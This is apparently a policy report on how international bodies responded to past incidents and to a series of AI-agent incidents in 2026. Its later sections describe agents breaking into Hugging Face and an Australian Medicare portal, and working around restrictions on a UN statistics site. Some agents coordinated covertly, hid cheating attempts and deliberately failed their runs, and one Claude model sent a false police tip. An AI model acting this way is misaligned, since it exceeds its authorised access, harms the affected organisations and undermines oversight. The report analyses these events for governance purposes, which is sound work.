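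The Council voted on the resolution on 2 November, in a meeting that lasted 42 minutes. Russia and China voted in favour; the United States, Britain and France voted against; and the other ten members abstained. The resolution received only two of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even if no member had opposed it, and the three votes against did not count as vetoes.

In explaining their votes, Britain, France and the United States called the allegations false, while several abstaining members raised concerns about procedure and proof. Ghana wanted a compelling prima facie case before any investigation, Mexico doubted that a commission could be formed and report in 28 days, and the United Arab Emirates wanted broad agreement first on what should trigger Article VI, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance*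 (2022). Norway objected that the accuser had drafted the resolution on its own complaint. China said that Russia's questions deserved answers.

Lentzos writes in *Biological weapon allegations* that Council members did not find Russia's evidence convincing. In that sense the procedure filtered out a weak complaint, but a genuine victim would have to go through the same steps. Ten weeks is a long time to wait for a meeting that the accused can deadlock, and the Council still has not agreed on how to design an Article VI investigation.

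Russia raised its allegations again at the BWC's review conference that winter and wanted the final document to call for further investigation of them (Arms Control Association's *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*). The dispute took up time that delegations could have spent strengthening the treaty.

### COVID-19

On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China picked up a public notice from the health authorities in Wuhan about cases of unexplained pneumonia. WHO asked the Chinese government about the cases on 1 January and got an answer on 3 January, although the International Health Regulations allow only 24 hours for a first reply. WHO's expert committee met on 22 and 23 January and could not agree on whether the outbreak was an international emergency. The Director-General declared one on 30 January, when 18 other countries already had cases.

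An independent panel led by former heads of government Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf judged in 2021 that WHO could have declared the COVID-19 emergency on 22 January 2020. The panel was at least as critical of governments, many of which did very little in February even after the declaration. WHO had issued its highest level of alert within a month of hearing about the outbreak, but it had no power to make governments act on it.

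WHO did all this without knowing where the virus came from, and the search for its origin went much more slowly. WHO's members asked for an inquiry in May 2020. The international experts arrived in Wuhan in January 2021, a year after the outbreak, and worked with Chinese scientists on a joint study. In March they reported that the virus had probably passed from an animal to people through another species, and that a laboratory accident was "extremely unlikely". The same day, the Director-General said that the team had struggled to get raw data and that the laboratory hypothesis needed more work.

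In July 2021 WHO proposed a second phase of research into the origins of COVID-19, including audits of laboratories in Wuhan. China publicly rejected the proposal. A new group of WHO advisers reported in June 2025 that most of the available evidence suggested the virus had spread from animals, but they could not rule out a laboratory accident. China had still not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or the information the advisers wanted about the city's laboratories.

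WHO's right to warn of an outbreak, whatever its cause, worked fairly well, but the inquiry stopped because WHO had no right of entry. A government could obstruct an investigation of an AI developer in the same way, by accepting a visit, controlling which records the visitors saw, and then refusing a second visit.

### Exercises about an outbreak nobody can explain

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has run exercises for senior officials and experts on outbreaks that look natural but are deliberate. It ran them with the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. In the 2019 exercise, players faced a plague outbreak that turned out to be deliberate. In the 2021 scenario, terrorists released a monkeypox strain they had engineered to resist vaccines, and about 270 million people died over eighteen months.

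Players in the 2021 exercise learned the cause of the outbreak only gradually, as real officials would. NTI's report, *Strengthening Global Systems to Prevent and Respond to High-Consequence Biological Threats* (2021), identified a gap between WHO, which does not investigate attacks, and the Secretary-General's Mechanism, which acts only on an allegation. A government with an unexplained outbreak may have no grounds to allege an attack.

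NTI therefore proposed a Joint Assessment Mechanism in the Secretary-General's office, which would examine outbreaks of unknown origin before anyone had to make an accusation. It would bring together public health and security expertise and keep analysts working between emergencies, so they could start analysing data from many sources while diplomats negotiated a visit. Putting it outside WHO would also protect WHO's relations with health ministries, which might report less if they thought a security inquiry would follow.

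The proposal deals sensibly with whom to call when the cause is unclear, but it does less about access. Analysts in New York could have compared published genomes and travel data in early 2020, but they would still have needed China's permission to see the Wuhan laboratories' records. The mechanism is still only a proposal, and the exercises are weak evidence that it would work, since NTI wrote the scenarios and no player got to try it.

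No AI-enabled biological attack is publicly known. The closest public cases, such as the ricin plot in Gujarat, were stopped by police or never got far. An attack might have gone unrecognised, but on the available evidence none of the biological bodies has yet had to respond to a case in which AI helped the attacker.

### Three cyberattacks on NATO members

In April 2007 Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn. Riots followed, and for about three weeks attackers flooded the websites of Estonian ministries, banks and newspapers with traffic until many stopped working. The cyberattacks killed nobody, and the networks recovered. Ministers discussed Article 5, NATO's collective defence clause, but Estonia's defence minister, Jaak Aaviksoo, said publicly that no NATO defence minister would at that time define a cyberattack as a clear military action.

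NATO sent experts to observe and advise after the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia. Estonia suspected Russia, which denied involvement and refused a request for legal assistance in tracing the attackers. Estonian courts convicted one person, an ethnic Russian student living in Estonia, and fined him the equivalent of about $1,600. NATO as a body never attributed the attacks, but they led it to adopt its first cyber defence policy in early 2008.

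On 27 June 2017 attackers used an update to a Ukrainian accounting program to plant NotPetya, a destructive worm that spread to companies around the world. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers, and the White House later put the total cost at more than $10 billion. The day after the attack, NATO's Secretary General, Jens Stoltenberg, reminded reporters that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, but no ally asked to invoke it. Lawyers at the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia doubted that the effects amounted to an armed attack.

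Nearly eight months later, in February 2018, Britain, the United States and several of their allies blamed the Russian military. The United States imposed sanctions in March, but the EU did not impose its own until July 2020. Denmark had no international body to ask for a ruling, and a ruling probably would not have come sooner, because the governments with the best intelligence were deciding for themselves when to publish.

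Albania has publicly come closer than any other NATO ally to invoking Article 5 over a cyberattack. On 15 July 2022 attackers shut down the Albanian government's online services, which most citizens needed for ordinary paperwork. Albania asked for help, and the FBI and Microsoft investigated. On 7 September the prime minister, Edi Rama, blamed Iran, cut off diplomatic relations and gave Iranian diplomats 24 hours to leave. Iran denied responsibility. On 9 September a second attack hit Albania's border control system.

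Rama later said he had considered invoking Article 5 but decided against it out of respect for the allies who would have had to respond. NATO's Council condemned the attack on 8 September and acknowledged that Albania and other allies had attributed it to Iran. The United States imposed sanctions the following day. Albania held an elected seat on the UN Security Council at the time, but the Security Council took no action.

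NATO's response to cyberattacks on its members has since become something of a routine. The victim investigates, names the culprit and takes most of the diplomatic risk, and NATO offers political support within days of the announcement. In May 2025, for example, Czechia attributed an attack on its foreign ministry to a group linked to China's security ministry. In NATO's *Statement of solidarity by the North Atlantic Council* (2025), the allies acknowledged that Czechia had made the attribution and condemned malicious cyber activity, but did not jointly make the accusation.

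The allies had good reason not to invoke Article 5 in any of the three cases, because none was clearly an armed attack. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how NATO would handle an incident that clearly was one.

### The AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, attackers began to use AI agents for intrusions on a much larger scale. Many used Artex, a freely available tool designed for companies to test their own defences. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agents worked faster and more cheaply than human attackers, but they exploited no new kinds of weakness and were noisy enough to detect easily.

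Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). AI probably played a part in many of them. On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of campaigns that had targeted governments, police and critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that the American cyber agency CISA had already responded to "numerous" such attacks, but that the FBI named no culprits and announced no arrests.

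The European Commission detected the attack on its own systems on 22 October, confirmed it on 26 October and took several applications offline, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026). It contacted CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, and the EU's data protection supervisor. The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests and other staff services for more than ten days (Martin, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, 2026).

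The Commission did not publicly disclose the October cyberattack on the EU until 19 November, four weeks after it was detected and after journalists had reported it. This was the first time the EU had reported an attack with an AI tool, according to AP's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026). The Commission would not say who was behind the attack.

In late October, hackers also stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported. The hackers had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked one of the company's AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

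The UN once had a panel of experts that could have investigated the Binance theft. The panel monitored the Security Council's sanctions on North Korea, and in early 2024 it reported that it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean attacks on cryptocurrency companies, worth about $3 billion. Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate that March. Eleven countries now monitor the sanctions outside the UN, but their group lacks the official status of a UN body.

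No government is publicly known to have taken any of these attacks to NATO or the UN. No ally has announced a request for consultations under Article 4, and no state appears to have brought a case to the Security Council. NATO held its annual cyber conference on 18 November, the day before the Commission's confirmation, and participants discussed the alliance's dependence on civilian networks, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO grapples with civilian tech reliance as cyber defence plans intensify* (2026). Governments may have shared information privately or used the UN contact directory, neither of which would leave much public trace.

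The reasons for this are fairly ordinary. Most of the victims did not know who had attacked them, so they had nobody to accuse at NATO or the UN. The damage was also well below the level of an armed attack. The Commission could not have requested NATO consultations, because only member states can. And if basic security measures would have stopped nearly all of the attacks, as the British agency believes, a government would get more help from its own technicians than from consulting 31 NATO allies.

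### Did it help to have a forum?

The table covers only what international bodies did. National governments and companies did most of the remaining work.

| Case | Notification | Facts | Attribution | Assistance | Collective measures | New rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | No | No | No | No significant role | No | No direct result |
| Syria, 2013 | UN Secretary-General | UN team confirmed five attacks | Outside the team's mandate | No significant role | Security Council ordered disarmament | No |
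| Russia's complaint, 2022 | BWC parties, then Security Council | Council declined to investigate | No consensus | Not relevant | No | No |
| COVID-19 | WHO, after it asked China | WHO inquiry, incomplete | Origin unresolved | WHO advice and supplies | WHO recommendations, not binding | Amended health regulations, Pandemic Agreement |
| Estonia, 2007 | NATO | No | No | NATO experts | No | NATO cyber policy |
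| NotPetya, 2017 | No single body | No | Individual governments | No significant role | EU sanctions after three years | No direct result |
| Albania, 2022 | NATO | No | NATO acknowledged allies' findings | Mostly from one ally and a company | NATO condemnation | No |
| AI-assisted attacks, autumn 2026 | None publicly known outside the EU | CERT-EU, for the Commission | No | CERT-EU, for the Commission | No | None so far |

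Several of these cases, taken alone, suggest that international forums made little difference. The FBI investigated the 2001 anthrax letters without one. Albania belonged to NATO and sat on the Security Council when it was hit by cyberattacks in 2022, but its most useful technical help came from the FBI and Microsoft. Syria gave up its declared chemical weapons after the United States threatened it and struck a deal with Russia. WHO had far more detailed rules than any that exist for cyberattacks, yet China withheld data from it.

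The international procedures did make some difference. Inspectors were already in Damascus when Ghouta was attacked on 21 August 2013, only because Syria had used the UN Secretary-General's Mechanism in March to request an investigation of an attack at Khan al-Assal. Without the Mechanism, independent experts would have reached Ghouta much later, if at all, and their evidence would have been closer to the weaker evidence they had for Khan al-Assal. In 2022, the Biological Weapons Convention's procedures gave governments that did not want to take sides a standard for judging Russia's documents. In 2021, China had to publicly refuse a specific WHO proposal for studying the origins of COVID-19. It lost some credibility, but not enough to make it change its position.

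So forums seem to have affected who spoke, what investigators could examine and how governments justified themselves. They had much less effect on whether anyone faced consequences, and neither the UN nor NATO identified and punished a culprit in any of these cases. A loss of control may have no culprit to punish, so the first three effects matter more there. But a new body would need a way to get the developer's records within days, and the Syrian and Chinese cases suggest that governments will not easily grant such access once an incident has begun.

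Eight cases are too few to settle the question, and these are not a representative sample. They are famous, mostly because something went badly wrong. They leave out the many outbreaks WHO deals with each year that health ministries report on time and that are little remembered outside the field, as well as quiet exchanges between cyber agencies. States also choose where to take a case partly based on where they expect to get help, so it is impossible to separate a forum's effect from a government's reasons for using it.

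## The OpenAI agent incidents of 2026 and the bodies that took them up

The OpenAI incidents of 2026 are the closest thing so far to a real test of where governments turn when an AI agent causes unintended harm. Between April and July, agents that OpenAI was training or testing broke into Hugging Face, sent thousands of requests to a statistics site run by UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD), and entered an Australian government portal on health spending. The victims took between about a week and several months to learn that the agents were OpenAI's. There is no public record of any government using an international procedure in response.

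### The breach of Hugging Face

Sources give different dates for the Hugging Face breach. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a UN News story, puts it between May and July. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, with roughly two and a half days inside the company's systems. OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise of those systems to 11 to 13 July.

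These dates are consistent because they describe different stages. In May, agents in OpenAI's research environment began leaving messages for one another in an internal software store, and some reached the internet without permission. Some also used Hugging Face credentials that other people had left exposed online, though OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the later breach. Agents got onto the internet again on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's live systems three days later. They ran code on 41 of its machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

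OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams noticed the messages and the internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to a hacking test, but they advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the software store. The responders took the store offline and told the software's maker about the flaw the next day. Testing resumed on 7 July, one day before the agents got out. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

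Hugging Face contacted the FBI before anyone knew of the link to OpenAI, according to Reuters' sources as relayed by Advance, a Croatian news site. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's public notice, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI found the connection through a separate alert on 19 July. The next day its staff discovered Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and called the company, which had already cancelled two of them. Hugging Face had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. So the two companies had been in contact for three days while each probably held part of the explanation. Two governments might have taken much longer than these two American companies, which had good engineers and no reason to distrust each other.

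### The UN trade agency

In late September UNCTAD disclosed that the more than 16,000 contacts OpenAI had reported to it took place between April and June. Arete News reported that the agency lost no confidential information and that its statistics service kept running.

Rowan H-J (2026), an outside researcher, was the first to publish the case, on 26 September. *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields* counts about 16,500 scans from 13 April to 19 June, which closely matches UNCTAD's figures. The agents seem to have been looking for ordinary trade and development data. When they could not get it, they guessed at addresses and worked around the site's restrictions. They also disguised some requests to get past a filter that did not exist.

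Rowan H-J considered it "highly likely" that the agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI had already confirmed that its agents were behind a burst of activity on several wikis. Someone had also used those wikis to look for and list UNCTAD data from 54 internet addresses, 45 of which were also used in the confirmed activity. Some of the pages the agents made had "CHATGPT" in their labels. The attribution relied on the wikis' access logs and a dataset from Transluce, an AI research group, so UNCTAD could hardly have made it from its own records.

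After the researcher's post, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company was reviewing the findings, had been in touch with the UN and was willing to brief it, according to the Chinese news report *独立报告：OpenAI智能体攻击联合国网站* (凤凰网, 2026). It is unclear when OpenAI first contacted the UN. The report also quotes Alex Stamos, who teaches cybersecurity at Stanford, as saying that the activity was close to hacking but was really very aggressive data collection.

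### The Australian health portal

The Australian case has by far the best public record because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct what happened. An internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual AI safeguards, was assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health body, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

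News reports give three dates for the intrusion. The tabled documents put it between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated it to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*. Both dates can be right, because it was still the afternoon of 18 June in New York, where Albanese was speaking. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives 18 July. That is almost certainly an error, because *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (Compton, 2026) also places the incident in June.

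OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and test runs. OpenAI told Australia on 10 September, in an email about a "security vulnerability" sent to an address the public can use to report flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw the email almost 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox. They spent the following days confirming that the flaw existed.

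The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the email nine days after it arrived. The institute belongs to the international network of such institutes and was probably the part of the government best able to understand the message.

Officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. Albanese then spoke by phone with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and made the breach public. He said the company had taken "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was unacceptable. The government's inquiry would also examine why Australia's security agencies had not noticed the breach.

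On 29 September OpenAI apologised and named four Australian agencies whose systems its models had accessed in June, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026). The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that the company also promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks. A week later one of its executives apologised again, this time to a parliamentary committee, at a hearing where Anthropic also appeared, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

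### Other developers' agents

On 25 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also misbehaved on the websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The agents had also tried the Education Department's site but obtained no non-public data, according to *Агенти OpenAI вийшли з-під контролю і проникли на сайти уряду США*, a Ukrainian news report from УНН.

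Other companies found similar problems once they looked. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic and Meta revealed that their own agents had hacked companies during tests that mistakenly gave the agents internet access, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. Anthropic paused training in late July.

Britain's AI Security Institute also had an incident, although no model escaped from a test environment, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. In a blog post quoted by CyberScoop, the institute said it had not anticipated how far the models would go. It is a little uncomfortable that a national institute caused such an incident, since governments would most likely ask these institutes for help with one.

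On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes how its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some US government sites. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

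In one of these cases, a small Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders in July. The site's operators marked it as spam. The police later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026). Albanese had used the same word about a different company a few weeks earlier.

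### Who told whom

The table sets out the chain of notification for the four cases with the clearest dates.

| Victim | When the agents acted | When the developer noticed | When the victim learned the cause | Public authorities involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July, after missed signals from May | 20 July, from OpenAI | FBI, contacted by Hugging Face |
| UNCTAD | 13 April–19 June | Unclear | By late September, from OpenAI | UNCTAD itself, as the victim |
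| Services Australia | 19 June | By 12 August | 11 September, from OpenAI's email of the day before | Australian national bodies, by 19 September |
| Philadelphia police | July | About two months later | About two months later, from Anthropic | The police themselves, as the victim |

In every case the developer told the victim directly, and no international body other than UNCTAD received a report. Nobody had the job of comparing the cases. An office that had received all the reports in August might have noticed that agents with harmless research tasks were forcing their way into public statistics sites on two continents. It might then have warned other statistics agencies to check their logs.

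The Australian dates also help to show how much time a better procedure could have saved. The news reached the national bodies 92 days after the intrusion. OpenAI took 54 days to find and record the incident and another 29 to send the email, and the Australian government took the last nine. A well-run international contact point would have saved most of those nine days. A duty to report within 24 hours of discovery, like the one the International Health Regulations impose on states, would have saved about another month. Only better monitoring by OpenAI could have shortened the first 54 days.

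### The UN Panel's brief

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did more in response to the Hugging Face breach than any other international body. It published its first thematic brief on 21 September, two months after OpenAI's disclosure, which is quick for a group whose main product is an annual report. The panel is advisory, so it could not demand evidence or order anyone to act.

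The brief uses the Panel's broad definition of loss of control, which does not require the loss to be permanent. Researchers had long expected loss of control to require a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, said all three had now occurred together in a real system. The Panel counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents hid their attempts to cheat, and some accepted failure in their own runs to help the others.

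The Panel concluded that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can reliably control today's AI agents, let alone more capable ones. It expects the problem to get harder as agents get better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do. Safeguards that work now might fail once agents understand them well enough to plan around them. Practices from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, are a good start, but the Panel doubts they will be enough.

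The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refuses to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. This position is reasonable, but it gives a minister little help in deciding how much to spend on the problem.

The Panel said that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security" because a local failure could spread across organisations and borders. In UN practice, the term usually means states acting together against a threat to peace, often through the Security Council. The breach plainly had not reached that level, and the Panel did not say it had. The remark is better read as suggesting which officials should be paying attention.

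The Panel published its brief two days before Australia's prime minister disclosed the Medicare breach and five days before the UNCTAD case became public. The only international assessment of the 2026 incidents therefore covers a breach of one American company by another's models, but not the cases in which the victims were a foreign government and the UN.

### Why no state used a formal procedure

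No state is publicly known to have used the UN cyber contact directory, asked for NATO consultations or complained to the Security Council about these incidents, though officials may have used the directory privately. The Council discussed AI on 23 September, when several company heads addressed it, but no government had brought a case.

Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York and the agents came from California, and the FBI had jurisdiction in both places. UNCTAD is not a state, so it could not have used procedures that only states can trigger.

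The Australian breach is the only clear case of agents run by a company in one country entering the systems of another country's government. It was possibly the first known hack of a government website by an AI agent, according to CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026). Australia is not a NATO member, so it could not invoke Article 4. It could have used the UN contact directory, but it shares intelligence with the United States every day and has little need of a UN list to find the right American official. Its prime minister could also telephone OpenAI's chief executive directly.

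How people classified the incidents also affected where they reported them. Hugging Face considered the breach a crime and went to the police. OpenAI called it a cyber incident, and its email to Australia described the Medicare intrusion as a vulnerability. The staff who read that email followed their normal practice of checking that a vulnerability is real and fixing it. They treated it as a flaw in their own portal, when the more important news was that an American company's agent had broken in without instructions.

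The Australian government's response fit all three descriptions. Albanese treated the incident as possible hacking and said the inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. Such charges may be hard to bring, because computer crime laws generally require intent. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, spoke of "misaligned behaviour" and stressed that nobody had asked the agent to do what it did, which is close to the definition of a loss of control. The government is also preparing AI safety legislation for 2027, as it might after any accident with a dangerous product.

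In calling for mandatory reporting, UNCTAD treats the events as accidents that will happen again. This is probably the most useful of the classifications for international purposes, because it does not require identifying a culprit.

Yet a different label would not have led Australia to a different international forum. As a hacking victim, Australia had no hostile state to accuse. There is no international regulator for faulty AI products, and the only body that had dealt with loss of control was a panel of scientists that cannot investigate. Australia also knew who was responsible, and the company cooperated, though late, so Australia could get the information and apology it wanted by itself. A poorer country with no AI institute and less influence in Washington might have struggled to get either.

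### Was it just bad security?

Many security specialists think that ordinary failures explain most of what happened. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* points out that the agents mostly used techniques that human attackers use, such as stealing credentials and exploiting software flaws. Haldar's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem. Joshua Saxe, a researcher, told Scientific American that better planning could have limited the breach, but acknowledged that he did not know the details of OpenAI's set-up.

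OpenAI's own report contains plenty of evidence for these critics. Many research tasks shared one set of credentials, staff let a suspicious test continue, and the company restarted testing two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal system.

But poor security explains how the agents got out, not why they tried to. Both explanations can be true, since a company can have weak security and also have agents that keep breaking through it to finish their tasks.

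The security explanation fits the Australian case less well than the Hugging Face breach, even though the Australian case did far less damage. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, so their hacking was not very surprising. The agent in Australia was working on a research question about medical spending, and it broke in when it met an obstacle. Marles said that the data had not been behind "a particularly high fence". A better portal would have kept the agent out, but a person with the same assignment would normally have stopped or sent an email.

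The economist Samuel Hammond, cited in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, distinguishes an AI that misbehaves, as OpenAI's agents did, from a true rogue AI that has escaped its servers and is evading human control. The agents were still trying to finish the tasks OpenAI had given them.

Whether OpenAI lost control of the agents depends on the part of July in question. On 5 July it shut them out of the system they had taken over, but by 8 July they had found another way onto the internet, so it could not reliably constrain them. On 20 July it began shutting down the tests, and there is no sign that the agents managed to keep them going. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, by the American security think tank IST, lists the breach as an indication on a warning scale that runs from normal operation to a fundamental compromise of control, and "early warning sign" is about the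 right description.

The incidents show that agents will sometimes break into real systems to finish a task, and that their developer can be among the last to know. It is unclear from these cases how often this happens. OpenAI searched billions of runs and disclosed a small number of serious cases, so the rate may be tiny, but the search would have missed anything its designers didn't think to look for. Most of the well-documented cases involve OpenAI's models over about four months, though reports from Anthropic, Meta and the British institute make it unlikely that the problem was limited to OpenAI.

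These incidents are weaker evidence about international bodies, because governments had little reason to start a formal procedure over some statistics and a few stolen files. Governments might behave differently after deaths or a long power cut. The damage was small partly because the agents were only trying to get the answers to a test, some trade figures and the cost of medicines.

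## Who called for an international AI agency after the 2026 incidents, and who refused

In the two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, heads of government, AI executives and a candidate for UN Secretary-General all called for international controls on AI. The best-known proposals for an IAEA-style agency date from 2023, and most of the proposals made in the autumn of 2026 were weaker, so the incidents may not have produced these calls.

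### Calls made before the incidents

OpenAI made one of the most detailed early proposals. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and two co-founders wrote that the world would probably eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they deployed their models. Altman and his colleagues wanted to exempt less powerful systems, and did not explain how to persuade states to agree.

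Three weeks later, in June 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only UN members could create one. The Security Council held its first meeting on AI the following month. China said the technology should not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*.

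In September 2024 Guterres's advisory body on AI decided against proposing an agency for the time being. It instead recommended a scientific panel and a regular dialogue, both of which now exist. It added that states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, mainly to share the technology and coordinate rules. The proposal did not involve inspectors.

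Calls for a UN agency were already common enough before the summer of 2026 that Nabil argued against them in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*. He doubted that a single agency could handle the different problems AI raises in each policy area, or manage the competing priorities of UN members. A body with a narrow mandate, such as loss-of-control incidents alone, would largely avoid the first objection but not the second.

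In February 2026, at an AI summit in Delhi, Altman again said that the world might need something like the IAEA, and that it should be able to respond quickly to changing circumstances. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the same summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). Guterres appealed for far-reaching worldwide controls at the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 July (Global Issues, *From AI to 'killer robots'*, 2026), fifteen days before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

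By mid-July, a leading AI company had proposed an inspection agency, the Secretary-General had supported the idea, and the United States had rejected anything of the kind. The incidents cannot have caused any of this. Any effect they had should be visible in who later joined the calls for an agency, what the new proposals contained, and whether their supporters referred to what the agents had done.

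### The nuclear comparison and the Finnish–Norwegian call

On 16 September Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian-Lebanese diplomat and Tonga's nominee to succeed Guterres, called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons (AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026)). She said in the interview that the world was close to a third world war in which AI would be a danger alongside nuclear weapons (Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), in Lithuanian). She also argued that the United States and China had to agree on AI's future.

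A-Baki was one of eight candidates, and she did not mention an agency in her reported remarks. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons does not imply one either, since the IAEA does not control the arsenals of countries that already have nuclear weapons. Someone who wants to treat AI like nuclear weapons could want inspections, a ban on testing, or an arms-control treaty between two powers. She emphasized Washington and Beijing, which is closest to the treaty.

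Five days later the leaders of Finland and Norway published a much more specific text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also asked UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems reach certain levels of capability.

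Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries supported the call at its launch, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They included Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. By the next day, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission. The first signatories from outside Europe included the leaders of Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Kazakhstan and Canada. But none of the Security Council's five permanent members had signed, including the United States and China, whose companies an agency would most need to inspect.

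Of the proposals that groups of governments made that autumn, the third request came closest to calling for an IAEA-style agency, but it still fell short. The word "explore" commits nobody to anything. An institution could "enable verification" by sending inspectors into laboratories, or merely by publishing test methods for countries to use themselves. The power to convene states would directly address the lack of a forum, but the trigger in the text is a capability threshold, not an incident, so it is unclear whether a breach like the one at Hugging Face would lead to a meeting.

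The signatories clearly had the incidents in mind, since their text refers to capable AI systems that got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. One signatory was Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, whose office had learned of the Medicare intrusion two days before the launch. The news very likely influenced his decision to sign.

### The Security Council on 23 September

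France used its presidency of the Security Council that month to arrange a ministerial briefing on the most advanced AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has both peaceful and harmful uses, and that this brings AI within the Council's remit.

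France's argument is about misuse, which is a sensible tactic because the Council has dealt with terrorists and weapons of mass destruction for decades and nobody disputes its right to do so. The argument is less useful for loss of control, where France would have had to argue that an accident at a private company can threaten international peace. The Council's 2014 decision on Ebola would have been a useful precedent for that. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* reported that the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, also called for an international framework to regulate AI.

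Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, said that any technology affecting warfare, sovereignty and geopolitical stability was the Council's business, and that the Council could not wait for a total collapse before organising a collective defence. He also warned against both too much regulation and too little.

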